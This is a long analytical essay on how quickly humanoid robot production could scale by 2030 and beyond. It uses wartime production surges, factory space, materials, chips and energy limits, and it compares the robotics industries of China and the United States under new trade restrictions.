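Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, and look for an answer in cases where war abruptly raised demand. They measure growth with a yearly multiplier, so 1.25 means output grew by 25 per cent in a year. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The final column shows what yearly humanoid output would be at the end of 2030 if it were 200,000 at the end of 2027 and grew at the same rate as each product did after its demand shock.

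| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Humanoids a year at the "after" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 17.9 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 20.1 million |
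| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 460,000 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 980,000 |

FPV (first-person-view) drones are small drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Their low multiplier is surprising, because Denain and Rivière also say production grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The worldwide count probably includes the many drones hobbyists were already buying, which would hide much of the growth in military drones.

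From these cases, Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock makes the yearly multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. That range covers the planes, tanks and shells. It leaves out synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, and the drones.

To apply it to humanoids, they suppose that a shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months. The calculation then goes roughly as follows:

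1. Doubling every nine months means a yearly multiplier of 2.52.
2. The shock raises this to between 3.5 (2.52 × 1.4) and 5.5 (2.52 × 2.2).
3. Three years at those rates multiply output by between 44 and 170.
4. Starting from 200,000, that gives 9 million to 34 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière round to 10–30 million.

Much of this range comes from the starting trend rather than the shock. Even without a shock, output that doubled every nine months would grow from 200,000 to 3.2 million in three years. Including the drone case would lower the bottom of the range to about 5 million.

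The top of the range needs a yearly multiplier of 5.5, which is higher than any in the table. The cases don't show that a shock multiplies the earlier growth rate. The products that sped up most after a shock had hardly been growing before it, as one would expect if there is a limit to how fast factories can expand. If the growth rates after the shock are a better guide than the ratios, the six cases give between 460,000 and 20 million humanoids a year, with a median of about 3 million.

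### How far the wartime cases carry over

The growth of American tank production before the shock most closely matches that of humanoids, and a forecast based on tanks alone would put humanoid output at about 18 million. But tanks were made in much smaller numbers. American factories built only a few hundred in 1940 and about 30,000 in their best year, which is far below the level at which the humanoid calculation starts. A small industry can grow that fast even without a war. Sales of electric cars in China, starting from 15,000 a year, multiplied by 4.1 in 2014 and by 3.5 in 2015. Between 2015 and 2018, as sales rose to a million, the average annual multiplier was only about 1.7.

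The sample also consists of industries that did expand. Products whose supply failed to keep up with a jump in demand are less likely to come to mind as examples of fast growth. Denain and Rivière consider some more distant cases in their notes, including satellites and GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. Those drugs were very profitable and demand for them was enormous, yet American regulators listed semaglutide, the best known, as in shortage from 2022 until early 2025.

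Wartime governments could also order factories to change what they made. American car sales fell from 3.8 million in 1941 to about 100 in 1943, by Cain's figures, because the government had switched the industry to making weapons. Todd uses this as a model for robots, since car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years. One reader of Todd's essay replied that people will still want cars, and will want them more if fewer are made. A robot maker would have to outbid car buyers for workers, buildings and machine tools, which is possible but slower than a government order.

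Armies also stuck with their designs. Soviet factories began building the T-34 tank in 1940 and changed it mainly to simplify it, until a better-armed version arrived in 1944. A robot maker in a boom would be under pressure to keep changing its design, because a rival whose robot had better hands could take its customers. Each new design makes some tooling useless and means starting the endurance tests again. A government could fix a standard design, but nobody yet knows which design would be best.

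On the other hand, a capable robot would be worth far more than any product in the table. If 10 million robots each saved their owners $10,000 a year, they would save $100 billion a year in total, about five times what Tesla plans to invest in 2026. Denain and Rivière note that manufacturers could then raise more capital than in any of their cases and would have stronger reasons to remove every obstacle. The reader who doubted the conversion of car plants also suggested multiplying wartime speeds by about five if superintelligent AI runs the expansion. That number is a guess, and Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers and engineers throughout.

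Profit is a strong incentive only once robots work well. Todd expects demand to be weaker if early robots are clumsy, and thinks some institutions won't allow robots until they outperform people. Wartime production dropped sharply as soon as the orders stopped, so suppliers may wait for firm contracts before they expand. Money also does little to shorten a 14-month endurance test. The American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build despite massive government funding and the urgency of war.

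Denain and Rivière's own estimates are mostly below the range they draw from history, which starts at 10 million humanoids a year. After considering factories and parts, they call 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable after a shock and 5 million to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These lower estimates are the better guide because they allow for most of 2028 being spent building capacity, and they put 10 million closer to the upper limit than the minimum.

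### A precedent for each stage

At production volumes up to about 100,000 a year, humanoids look most like consumer drones in their first years and Chinese electric vehicles in 2014 and 2015. Enthusiasts, public bodies and businesses that want attention can buy that many without much proof that the product pays for itself. Growth at this stage is fast but can stall, as it did for the drone maker Parrot in 2013.

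China's electric cars are the best precedent for growth from 100,000 to 1 million, because Chinese suppliers and officials are also behind most humanoids. The cars took three years. If humanoids pass 100,000 in 2027 and grow as fast, they will reach 1 million in 2030, which is about what Goldman Sachs and Bank of America expect. At the pace of early American cars, they would reach it in 2034. Interact Analysis forecasts just over 700,000 in 2035, which is slower growth than early American cars had. That would make sense if factories never find much use for humanoids.

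Electric cars took five years worldwide, and six in China, to get from 1 million to 10 million. At the same pace, humanoids would reach 10 million in 2035 or 2036, so Bank of America's forecast of 10 million in 2035 is demanding but has a precedent. Smartphones took two years, which humanoids could realistically match only if precision joints became as easy to buy as phone parts. The wartime cases are of little use until robots prove that they can do ordinary jobs.

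The precedents differ most once output passes 10 million a year. If humanoid output then grew by 3.5 million a year, as electric car sales do now, it would take about eight more years to reach 37.5 million a year, enough to sustain a fleet of 300 million. Smartphones went from 39 million to 486 million a year in six years, but they cost a few hundred dollars and people replaced them every two or three years. A humanoid that costs as much as a small car will probably spread more like a car, unless its price falls much further or it earns its owner an income.

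## Whether factories, materials and energy would suffice

The quickest way to build hundreds of millions of humanoids might be to take over the factories that now build cars. Todd estimates how many robots those factories could make by comparing weights:

1. The world builds about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg.
2. A robot weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would be enough for 1.7 billion robots.
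3. If converted factories handled only half as much weight as before, they would make 0.84 billion robots a year.

Todd rounds the result to a billion and thinks makers might reach that output in less than five years, much as car companies switched to making weapons in wartime. If car factories weren't converted, Todd expects growth to take far longer. Even if output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to rise from 10,000 robots to a billion. At 30 per cent a year, a pace that many large companies have sustained, it would take about 44 years.

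### Why weight is a poor measure

A reader of Todd's essay replied that the factory very rarely limits output. Car plants depend on layers of suppliers that fill whole regions, and a shortage of one item, such as memory chips, can stop the assembly line. The reader also argued that a robot with 240 independent movements would be slow to calibrate, and expected the step from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

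The point about suppliers is strong. Denain and Rivière's simple humanoid has 22 precision reducers, so building 0.84 billion robots a year would take about 18.6 billion reducers, roughly a thousand times what the world makes now. Todd's calculation shows that the car industry handles enough metal, but not that it could make robots from it, since the presses that stamp car doors can't cut small gears.

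The rest of the objection is too pessimistic. The average humanoid has about 36 independent movements, according to Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, which forecasts a rise towards 78. Calibration needn't limit output either. If every robot spent a whole day on a test stand, an industry making 10 million a year would need about 27,000 stands, which at 100 square feet each would take up 2.7 million square feet, a small fraction of the space needed for assembly. AgiBot already builds more than 50 robots a day, so 20 years looks too long.

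### Floor space for ten million robots

Denain and Rivière measure factories by area instead of weight. They start with Agility's RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume that it will reach 60 per cent of the target:

*6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet = about 0.09 robots per square foot a year*

Ten million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space. RoboFab now makes at most 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on its output rising at least twelvefold.

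The same source estimates that car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot. A converted plant would therefore make slightly fewer robots than it had made cars, and converting every car plant in the world would yield about 81 million robots a year. Todd's figure is ten times as high, which implies that plants could make more than nine robots in place of each car.

Tesla's plans are closer to Todd's figure. Its Optimus factory in Texas is part of an expansion of about 5.2 million square feet and could eventually make up to 10 million robots a year, according to Construction Owners' *Tesla Accelerates Giga Texas Expansion With Dedicated Optimus Robot Factory* (2026). Even if the factory took up the whole expansion, it would make 1.9 robots per square foot a year, about twenty times Denain and Rivière's density of 0.09. Nobody has run a humanoid plant at close to that rate, but a humanoid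 is much smaller than a car, so a mature plant should manage more than 0.09. At a third of Tesla's planned density, the world's car plants would have room to make more than 500 million robots a year.

Eleven factories the size of Tesla's in Texas would be enough to provide 110 million square feet, since Tesla has said that plant has over 10 million square feet of factory floor (Teslarati, 2022). Denain and Rivière's outdated estimate of about 20 factories for the same area may be based on the plant's earlier size, which Electrek's *Tesla is doubling the size of Gigafactory Texas* put at just over 5 million square feet.

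### Builders, staff and money

Denain and Rivière's 20 plants would take 40,000 people to build, at 2,000 construction workers per plant. They estimate that operating the plants would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. The lower figure is based on battery plants, which employ about as many people as it took to build them, and the upper figure is based on car plants, which employ two to three times as many as it took to build them.

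This range looks too low. The Texas plant had about 20,000 employees in 2023, so 11 like it would have 220,000. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at its ratio of workers to floor space, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000, although larger plants should need fewer people per robot. A few hundred thousand is a safer guess. Denain and Rivière point out that most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train people while the plants are being built.

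Money would be a larger obstacle if the robots were not yet earning any. Permit documents put the cost of Tesla's 5.2 million square feet at $5 billion to $10 billion, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026). At the same cost per square foot, 110 million square feet would cost roughly $100 billion to $200 billion. That is about five to ten times the roughly $20 billion that Tesla plans to invest in 2026, down from an earlier forecast of over $25 billion. The whole industry could raise that much for a robot that clearly replaced workers, but not for one used only for entertainment.

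Converting existing plants would save some of the money and time. Denain and Rivière cite Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. At 0.09 robots per square foot a year, a plant of that size could make 270,000 humanoids annually, so 37 such plants could make 10 million. Switching to robots would probably take longer than Ford's switch, because electric cars, like petrol cars, need bodies, seats and wheels.

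### Materials for 100 million robots a year

Roland Berger expects makers to build 100 million humanoids a year by 2050. In a middle scenario from Nikolic, of the commodities research firm CRU, production reaches that level in 2040 and 400 million a year by 2050. The next table shows what 100 million robots of 70 kg each would use.

The aluminium and copper figures are the midpoints of Nikolic's ranges. The steel row includes plastics and other materials Nikolic doesn't list separately, so it overstates the amount of steel. The battery is the 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack that Adamas Intelligence gives for Tesla's Optimus. The figure for world steel output is from worldsteel (2026), and those for the other metals are from three US Geological Survey summaries: Merrill's *Aluminum* (2026), Flanagan's *Copper* (2026) and Jaskula's *Lithium* (2026). The magnet figures are the rough ones used earlier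 for precision parts, and the figures in the two chip rows are even rougher.

| Input | Per robot | For 100 million robots | World output a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 35 kg | 3.5 million tonnes | 1,849 million tonnes | 0.2 per cent |
| Aluminium | 21 kg | 2.1 million tonnes | 74 million tonnes | 3 per cent |
| Copper | 6 kg | 600,000 tonnes | 29 million tonnes | 2 per cent |
| Lithium | 0.3 kg | 30,000 tonnes | 290,000 tonnes | 10 per cent |
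| Battery cells | 2.3 kWh | 230 million kWh | 2 billion kWh | 12 per cent |
| Magnets | 3 kg | 300,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes | 120 per cent |
| AI processors | 1 | 870,000 wafers | 17 million wafers (TSMC only) | 5 per cent |
| Working memory | 128 GB | 12.8 billion GB | 40 billion GB | 32 per cent |

Supplies of ordinary metals would not limit production. Steelmakers cut their output by 37 million tonnes in 2025, more than ten times what the robots would need. Aluminium smelters could have made 5.7 million tonnes more than they did, although nearly all the spare capacity is outside China, whose smelters ran at full capacity. Output of refined copper rose by 1.4 million tonnes in 2025, more than twice what the robots would need.

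S&P Global expects 10 billion humanoids to need 16.5 million tonnes of copper, or less than 2 kg each, while Adamas Intelligence's figures imply about 9 kg each. Even at 9 kg, 100 million robots would take 3 per cent of the world's refined copper. But S&P Global also projects a copper shortfall of 10 million tonnes by 2040, mostly for other reasons, so robot makers might have to pay more for it.

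Magnets are the only input in the table for which the robots could need more than today's entire output. A forecast cited by The Oregon Group implies output of about 220,000 tonnes in 2024, while MarketPublishers' *Global Nd-Fe-B Magnet Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts sales at 315,000 tonnes in 2025. The robots would need 95 to 136 per cent of current output, depending on which estimate is used.

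The amount of magnet material in each robot is just as uncertain. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* reports a projection of 3,200 tonnes for 890,000 humanoids in 2030, or 3.6 kg each. It also puts current demand below 35 tonnes for 50,000 to 100,000 robots, or at most 0.7 kg each. The current figure is presumably lower because most of today's robots are small. If makers could build useful robots with 0.7 kg of magnet material each, 100 million of them would need 70,000 tonnes.

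Supply should also grow. The forecast that The Oregon Group cites puts demand for magnets of this type above 880,000 tonnes in 2040. If producers met that demand, 100 million robots would use about a third of their output. Worn-out robots would later become a source of magnets too. The IEA estimates that recycling from all sources could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35 per cent by 2050.

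### Spare batteries and lithium

The table assumes one battery per robot, but a robot that works long hours may need two. Adamas Intelligence estimates that a 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack lasts about eight hours of mixed work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes the battery as the main reason robots are idle too much to match human workers, and suggests either swapping packs within minutes or fast charging during breaks. With one spare pack per robot, 100 million robots would use 23 per cent of the world's battery cells and about a fifth of its lithium.

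By these figures, making a billion robots a year would take about as much lithium as miners produced in 2025, or twice as much with spare packs, not the ten times that some people fear. Lithium output rose by 31 per cent that year, and at that rate would double in less than three years. Makers could also switch to sodium-ion batteries, which contain no lithium, or use cables to power robots that stay in one place.

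### Chips and Musk's Terafab

Each robot needs at least one processor to run its AI. Suppose the processor measures 400 square millimetres, about half the largest size that standard chip-making equipment can print. A wafer, the silicon disc from which factories cut chips, would have room for about 140 of these processors, of which perhaps 115 would work. At one processor each, one million robots would take about 8,700 wafers. Ten million would take about 87,000, which a plant that makes 50,000 wafers a month could produce in less than two months.

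Musk expects chips to be a much bigger problem. On the July 2026 investor call, he said that without a new chip complex called Terafab, Tesla could scale Optimus only so far because it "simply won't have enough AI chips". Tesla had already ordered equipment for a development plant in Austin (Chen, 2026, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab*). The main complex will be in Grimes County, Texas, with initial spending of $16.8 billion and over 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). That is almost as much floor space as Denain and Rivière's plants for 10 million robots. The first phase is probably much smaller than that, because the complex would employ at least 3,000 people, and 3,000 would be only one for every 33,000 square feet.

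The number of processors in the robots can't by itself justify a project of this size. On the same call, Musk said that Samsung and TSMC were spending tens of billions of dollars on plants that would make chips for Optimus and Tesla's self-driving taxis. The claim makes more sense as a prediction that robot makers will have to compete for chips with data centres, which buy the same advanced kind and can pay more for them. Only part of TSMC's capacity is advanced enough to make these chips. If that part is a quarter, 100 million robots would need 20 per cent of it, compared with 5 per cent of TSMC's total capacity. Terafab would not end the competition, because it is meant to supply SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI as well as Tesla (Yu, 2026, *Inside Terafab*).

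Memory is a better reason for concern. If each robot had 128 gigabytes, the maximum for Nvidia's Thor robot computer, 100 million robots would need as much memory as 1.6 billion phones with 8 gigabytes each, more phones than the world buys in a year. Musk called current memory prices "pretty insane" and thanked the manufacturer Micron for reserving a large share for Tesla. Robots with smaller AI models could use less memory, and Unitree's basic H2 runs on an ordinary Intel processor, but a robot able to do most manual jobs will probably need more memory than the most basic robots have.

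Terafab will be too late to help with the first Optimus robots. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips. A delay of two or three years after that would matter little if Tesla were still making thousands of robots a week, because Samsung and TSMC could supply the chips for them.

### Electricity for 300 million robots

Todd puts the power draw of Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, close to the 320 watts implied by the battery life of Unitree's H2. If a fleet of 300 million robots worked without a break, it would use

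*300 million × 0.3 kW × 8,760 hours = 788 billion kWh, or about 790 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year*

The world generates roughly 32,000 TWh a year, so the fleet would use about 2.5 per cent of it. If each robot more realistically worked 12 hours a day and lost a tenth of its electricity in charging, the fleet would use about 440 TWh, or 1.4 per cent. If all that work were strenuous, at the 500 watts that Adamas Intelligence gives for intensive activity, the total would be about 730 TWh, or 2.3 per cent. World generation has been growing by about 3 per cent a year, so one year's growth could power the whole fleet in each case.

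Computing outside the robots could add a lot to this electricity use. If ten robots shared one data-centre processor that ran all the time and drew 1 kilowatt including cooling, the fleet would need 30 million processors and another 263 TWh a year. If each robot needed its own processor, the data centres would use more than 2,600 TWh a year, over three times as much as the robots themselves would use working full time. Power plants and grid connections could then become a serious limit, and robots would compete for them with every other use of AI.

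### Which input would run short first

Robot makers can usually buy a small share of an industry's output easily. Once they want a tenth of it, they have to outbid other customers or wait for suppliers to expand. The next table shows how many robots a year would require a tenth of the current supply of each input. It assumes that each robot needs one battery and that a quarter of TSMC's capacity is suitable for AI processors.

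| Input | Robots a year that would use a tenth of it |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 50,000 |
| Floor space of the world's car plants, at 0.09 robots per square foot | 8 million |
| Magnets | 8 million |
| Working memory | 31 million |
| AI processors | 49 million |
| Battery cells | 87 million |
| Lithium | 97 million |
| Aluminium | 350 million |
| Copper | 480 million |
| Steel | 5.3 billion |

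Robot production would reach a tenth of the supply of reducers well before it reached that share of any other part. The industry is already shipping robots at a rate above 50,000 a year, so the one-tenth mark is where competition for parts begins rather than a limit on production.

Factory space and magnets rank equally in the table, but a magnet shortage would probably be harder to fix. A company can convert a car plant within a year, whereas the IEA reports that obtaining some of the equipment for rare-earth processing and magnet making can take several years outside China. Memory ranks next, though its position depends on how much AI companies are buying at the time. If data centres keep taking most of the new supply, robot makers could run short of memory well before they reach 31 million robots a year.

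Todd's 0.84 billion robots a year would need ten times as many magnets as the world makes today, almost three times as much memory and nearly all of its battery cells, but only a quarter of its aluminium and a sixth of its copper. Closing the car industry to make room would free a great many batteries but far fewer magnets. According to a forecast reported by Argus Media, electric cars used only a little over 60,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnet material in 2025, enough for about 20 million robots.

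## Whether China or the United States can scale up faster

Chinese companies shipped more than 97 per cent of the humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, according to GDN Online (2026), and most of the parts come from China too. American companies lead in AI models and chips, and American employers pay wages high enough to justify an expensive robot. China's strengths matter more as long as parts and factories limit production, but America's will if the limit is what the robots can do.

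### Parts makers within 200 kilometres

Denain and Rivière argue that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers can improve designs much faster than their more scattered Japanese rivals because they work in the same industrial clusters. The cluster around Shanghai includes the two largest humanoid makers and several makers of joints and reducers. The distances below are straight lines between city centres.

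| Company | City | Main robot products | Distance from Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Shanghai | Humanoids | – |
| Leaderdrive | Suzhou | Strain-wave reducers | 85 km |
| Tuopu | Ningbo | Complete joints | 150 km |
| Nanpeng | Changzhou | Planetary and strain-wave reducers | 155 km |
| Unitree | Hangzhou | Humanoids and four-legged robots | 165 km |
| Laifual | Shengzhou | Strain-wave reducers | 190 km |

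A van can carry parts from Suzhou to AgiBot in an afternoon. Suppose a local machine shop takes three days to cut a revised joint housing, delivery takes one day and AgiBot tests the part for two. AgiBot can then try ten versions in 60 days. An American maker that orders from the same shop and waits five days for air freight and customs can try only six. These times are assumed, but they are realistic for a simple metal part.

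Being close to a supplier helps less with parts that are slow to make or test. A hardened gear can take weeks to make, and an endurance test can take more than a year, wherever the customer is.

China's electric-car industry also helps its robot makers. It produces motors, power electronics and magnets on a scale no other country matches, according to RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026), which summarises a McKinsey report. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) lists investment in car making among the causes of China's strength in industrial robots, along with industrial policy, plentiful capital and pressure on the workforce. Car motors are too large for robots, but their makers know how to wind motors, machine housings and cut costs every year.

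### Nine months or two years

Denain and Rivière estimate that a determined company can build a factory in China in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more common. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months.

Slow construction forces American makers to forecast demand further ahead. If demand doubles every nine months, a company starting a nine-month project has to plan for twice today's demand, while one starting a two-year project has to plan for more than six times as much. A wrong forecast leaves the company with an empty building or too little capacity.

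American companies can avoid much of this delay by converting car plants. Judging by cases such as Ford's Louisville plant, conversion takes 6 to 10 months. Tesla began making Optimus in Fremont roughly six months after it started converting its old car line, though only in small numbers. Conversion helps with assembly but does little to increase the supply of precision gears and screws.

### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

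Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, a prototype from late 2023, cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026), an investment newsletter, attributes the estimate to Morgan Stanley and dates it to 2025, while RoboHorizon identifies the robot model.

Magnets explain little of the $85,000 difference, because those in a full-size robot cost only a few hundred dollars. Gears, screws, motors and encoders account for far more of it. Suppliers outside China tend to make these parts in small batches, pay higher wages and serve customers, such as aircraft makers, who will pay for extreme precision. Tesla reportedly saved $2,200 on each roller screw by making it in-house. An Optimus has 14 of them, so the savings would come to about $31,000 per robot, more than a third of the difference.

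Some of the difference may reflect quality. Morgan Stanley says Chinese suppliers are still working to close a "precision gap", so some of the more expensive parts are probably better.

Finished robots differ much less in price. Chinese humanoids are on average at least 20 per cent cheaper than foreign ones, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Chan cites. The most likely reason for the smaller gap is that foreign makers also buy Chinese parts. The $131,000 estimate indicates what a robot could cost without those parts.

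During the 2025 trade war, analysts told Sun, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, that Tesla might never reach its $20,000 target without Chinese suppliers. Apptronik, another American maker, aims to keep its parts bill below $50,000 while using suppliers in Texas and Mexico, according to Sacra. If it succeeds with few Chinese parts, that would suggest Morgan Stanley's higher figure reflects small orders rather than a lasting cost of avoiding Chinese suppliers.

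### American chips, money and wages

Chan reports that the United States is ahead by some measures in the AI that controls robots. Chinese makers also use American chips, such as the Nvidia computer in Unitree's H2 Plus. China is ahead in collecting data to train robots, but Eric Guo, the founder of the Shenzhen company AI² Robotics, told Chan that gathering enough data from varied settings could take years.

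American companies can also raise enough money to build a parts industry. Leaderdrive plans a plant that would make a million reducers a year. Ten plants of that size would supply about 450,000 robots a year and, if they cost twice as much to build as in China, would require about $4 billion, a fifth of what Tesla plans to invest in 2026. Money would not be the main obstacle for a company sure of its customers, though even a well-funded company couldn't quickly train experienced machinists or shorten the wait for grinding machines.

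American employers have more to gain from each robot because they pay higher wages. If a $46,000 robot works 12 hours a day for three years at half a person's speed, it does an hour's worth of human work for about $14, including maintenance, compared with about $20 for an American manual worker. A Chinese factory worker typically earns between a quarter and a third of the American's wage, so a Chinese employer would lose money on the same robot.

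The largest American employers could also order humanoids in bulk. Amazon has about 1.5 million employees and already uses more than a million robots in its warehouses. If humanoids proved worthwhile there, Amazon alone could order more than the whole industry has made so far.

### China's plan and its warning about a bubble

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, promotes "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls a physical body, as one of several new industries. It also targets research spending growth of more than 7 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency's *15th Five Year Plan* (2026). Thousands of regional and industry plans now have to match the national plan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. In March 2025 the government also announced a venture fund meant to attract about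 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies.

State orders may help more than grants. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes a deadlock in which suppliers won't invest in dedicated production lines because orders are small, and orders stay small because the robots are expensive. Chinese state firms and local governments help break this deadlock by buying robots that don't yet pay for themselves.

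In late 2025 China's industry ministry set up a committee to write standards for humanoids, with the founders of Unitree and AgiBot among its vice-chairs. If makers agreed on common sizes for joints and connectors, a supplier could sell the same reducer to many of them. But a standard set too early could lock makers into a poor design.

The government also fears that it has encouraged too many similar companies. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble in an industry with more than 150 makers, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). More than half were start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li Chao, the agency's spokeswoman, said that a flood of near-identical products could squeeze out research, according to The Report's *China has warned that the hype around humanoid robots*. Excluding AgiBot and Unitree,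 makers worldwide shipped an average of fewer than 50 humanoids each in 2025.

Many of China's robot companies will probably fail. That need not slow China down much, because the survivors can hire the failed companies' engineers and buy their machines cheaply.

### The American ban on foreign robots

American policy has so far done more to keep foreign robots out than to help companies build robots at home. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives in June 2026 that the government was studying imports of state-subsidised Chinese robots, according to AsiaOne's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). Those robots already faced tariffs. A Chinese industry expert replied in Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026) that Chinese robots sell because they are competitive.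 Unitree has received only small government grants, which partly supports the expert's claim, though its accounts don't show how much it gained from state customers.

On 28 July the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. Companies can't import or sell new models without approval from the Department of War. The notice cites dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that someone could take control of the robots or use them to spy on Americans. The restriction covers humanoids, four-legged robots and most wheeled robots, but not stationary factory arms. Models that already had authorisation can remain on sale.

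A robot assembled in the United States can still count as foreign. To count as American, according to the law firm Sidley's guide *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot must have American components that make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost, and 75 per cent from 2029. Parts from allies such as Japan don't count as American. A maker that imports all its actuators will fail the test, because actuators make up too much of the component cost.

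The test is based on cost, so expensive American parts make it easier to pass. The next table shows the test's results for the Optimus Gen 2 if every American part costs 2.85 times as much as its Chinese equivalent, which is the ratio between Morgan Stanley's two figures. The working life, speed and maintenance are the same as above.

| Source of parts | Parts bill | Cost of an hour's worth of human work |
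|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers | $46,000 | $14 |
| 65 per cent American by cost | $80,000 | $24 |
| 75 per cent American by cost | $90,000 | $27 |
| No Chinese parts | $131,000 | $40 |

The robot is cheaper than a $20-an-hour worker if it is built with Chinese parts, but more expensive under the 65 per cent rule. If it worked as fast as a person, every figure in the last column would halve, so better AI could make up for the cost of the rule.

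Makers that don't meet the threshold can apply for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They have to say how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest.

On 28 October President Trump signed a second measure, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026). It declares these imports a threat to national security and orders trade talks, with a report due by late April 2027. It sets no tariffs yet, according to *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026). Unlike the July ban, it also covers factory machinery and separate components. A tariff on machine tools would raise the cost of the gear factories that American robot makers need.

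Congress has focused on what the government buys. In July the House passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating Chinese humanoids (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). Another bill would create a commission of 18 experts with two years to deliver its final recommendations, according to The Robot Report. At the nine-month doubling time, humanoid output would grow more than sixfold in those two years.

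The United States still has no equivalent of the robotics goals in China's five-year plan. In late 2025 the Trump administration was considering an executive order on robotics, according to Robotics 24/7's *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China*. The Pentagon could become an important early customer, having requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, according to IEEE RAS's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*. But that category also includes drones and other vehicles.

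China said it would take "all necessary measures" in response to the July ban, according to *US bans imports of foreign-made humanoid robots ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). The ban does little harm to Chinese makers for now because most of their customers are in China. Tighter Chinese licensing of magnet exports would hurt American makers much more.

### Japan and South Korea

Japanese companies supply and compete with both countries. Harmonic Drive Systems is Leaderdrive's main foreign rival, and many Chinese factories use Japanese machine tools. FANUC and Yaskawa, which make factory arms, have announced investments in American production, according to Yam News' *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安* (2026). Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components company Novanta, worries most about American shortages of sensors, actuators and precision gears. Japan makes all of these well, but they would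 count towards the 65 per cent only if its suppliers made them in the United States.

South Korea is closer to being a third competitor. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and plans to build their joint robot plant in the United States. Its parts company, Hyundai Mobis, is due to supply the actuators for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid. If Mobis makes them in South Korea, Atlas will probably fail the American content test. Counting parts from allies as domestic might speed up American production more than tariffs would.

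### Does an early lead last?

Solar panels, often cited as proof that a Chinese lead in manufacturing lasts, also show that an early leader can lose. Japan's Sharp was the largest maker of solar cells in the early 2000s, and German subsidies created much of the early demand. The IEA estimated in 2022 that China had more than 80 per cent of world capacity at every main stage of panel production, which shows how strong Chinese factories are once a product is standardised.

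Electric cars are a closer parallel. Early orders from public fleets gave Chinese battery and motor makers practice, and in 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Sales of humanoids to state firms and theme parks could help Chinese suppliers in the same way.

Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, is the best counterexample. It sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, but less than 5 per cent by 2013, when it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Its phones were well made, but Apple's and Google's software was better. If an American company is the first to build a robot that can do ordinary jobs without help, Chinese makers will get little protection from having built thousands of robots that can dance. China could still make much of the hardware, as it did for the iPhone, unless trade barriers prevent it.

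### Who leads now and what could change by 2028

| Stage | Leader in late 2026 | Evidence by 2028 that would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | China, with Japan strong in precision gears and machine tools | An American maker meets the 65 per cent rule with a parts bill below $60,000 |
| Assembly | China, by a wide margin | Tesla sustains 10,000 robots a week |
| AI | United States, though China collects more robot data | Chinese robots with Chinese chips match American ones on the same factory jobs |
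| Deployment | China in numbers; neither country in proven useful work | A large American employer reorders tens of thousands of robots |

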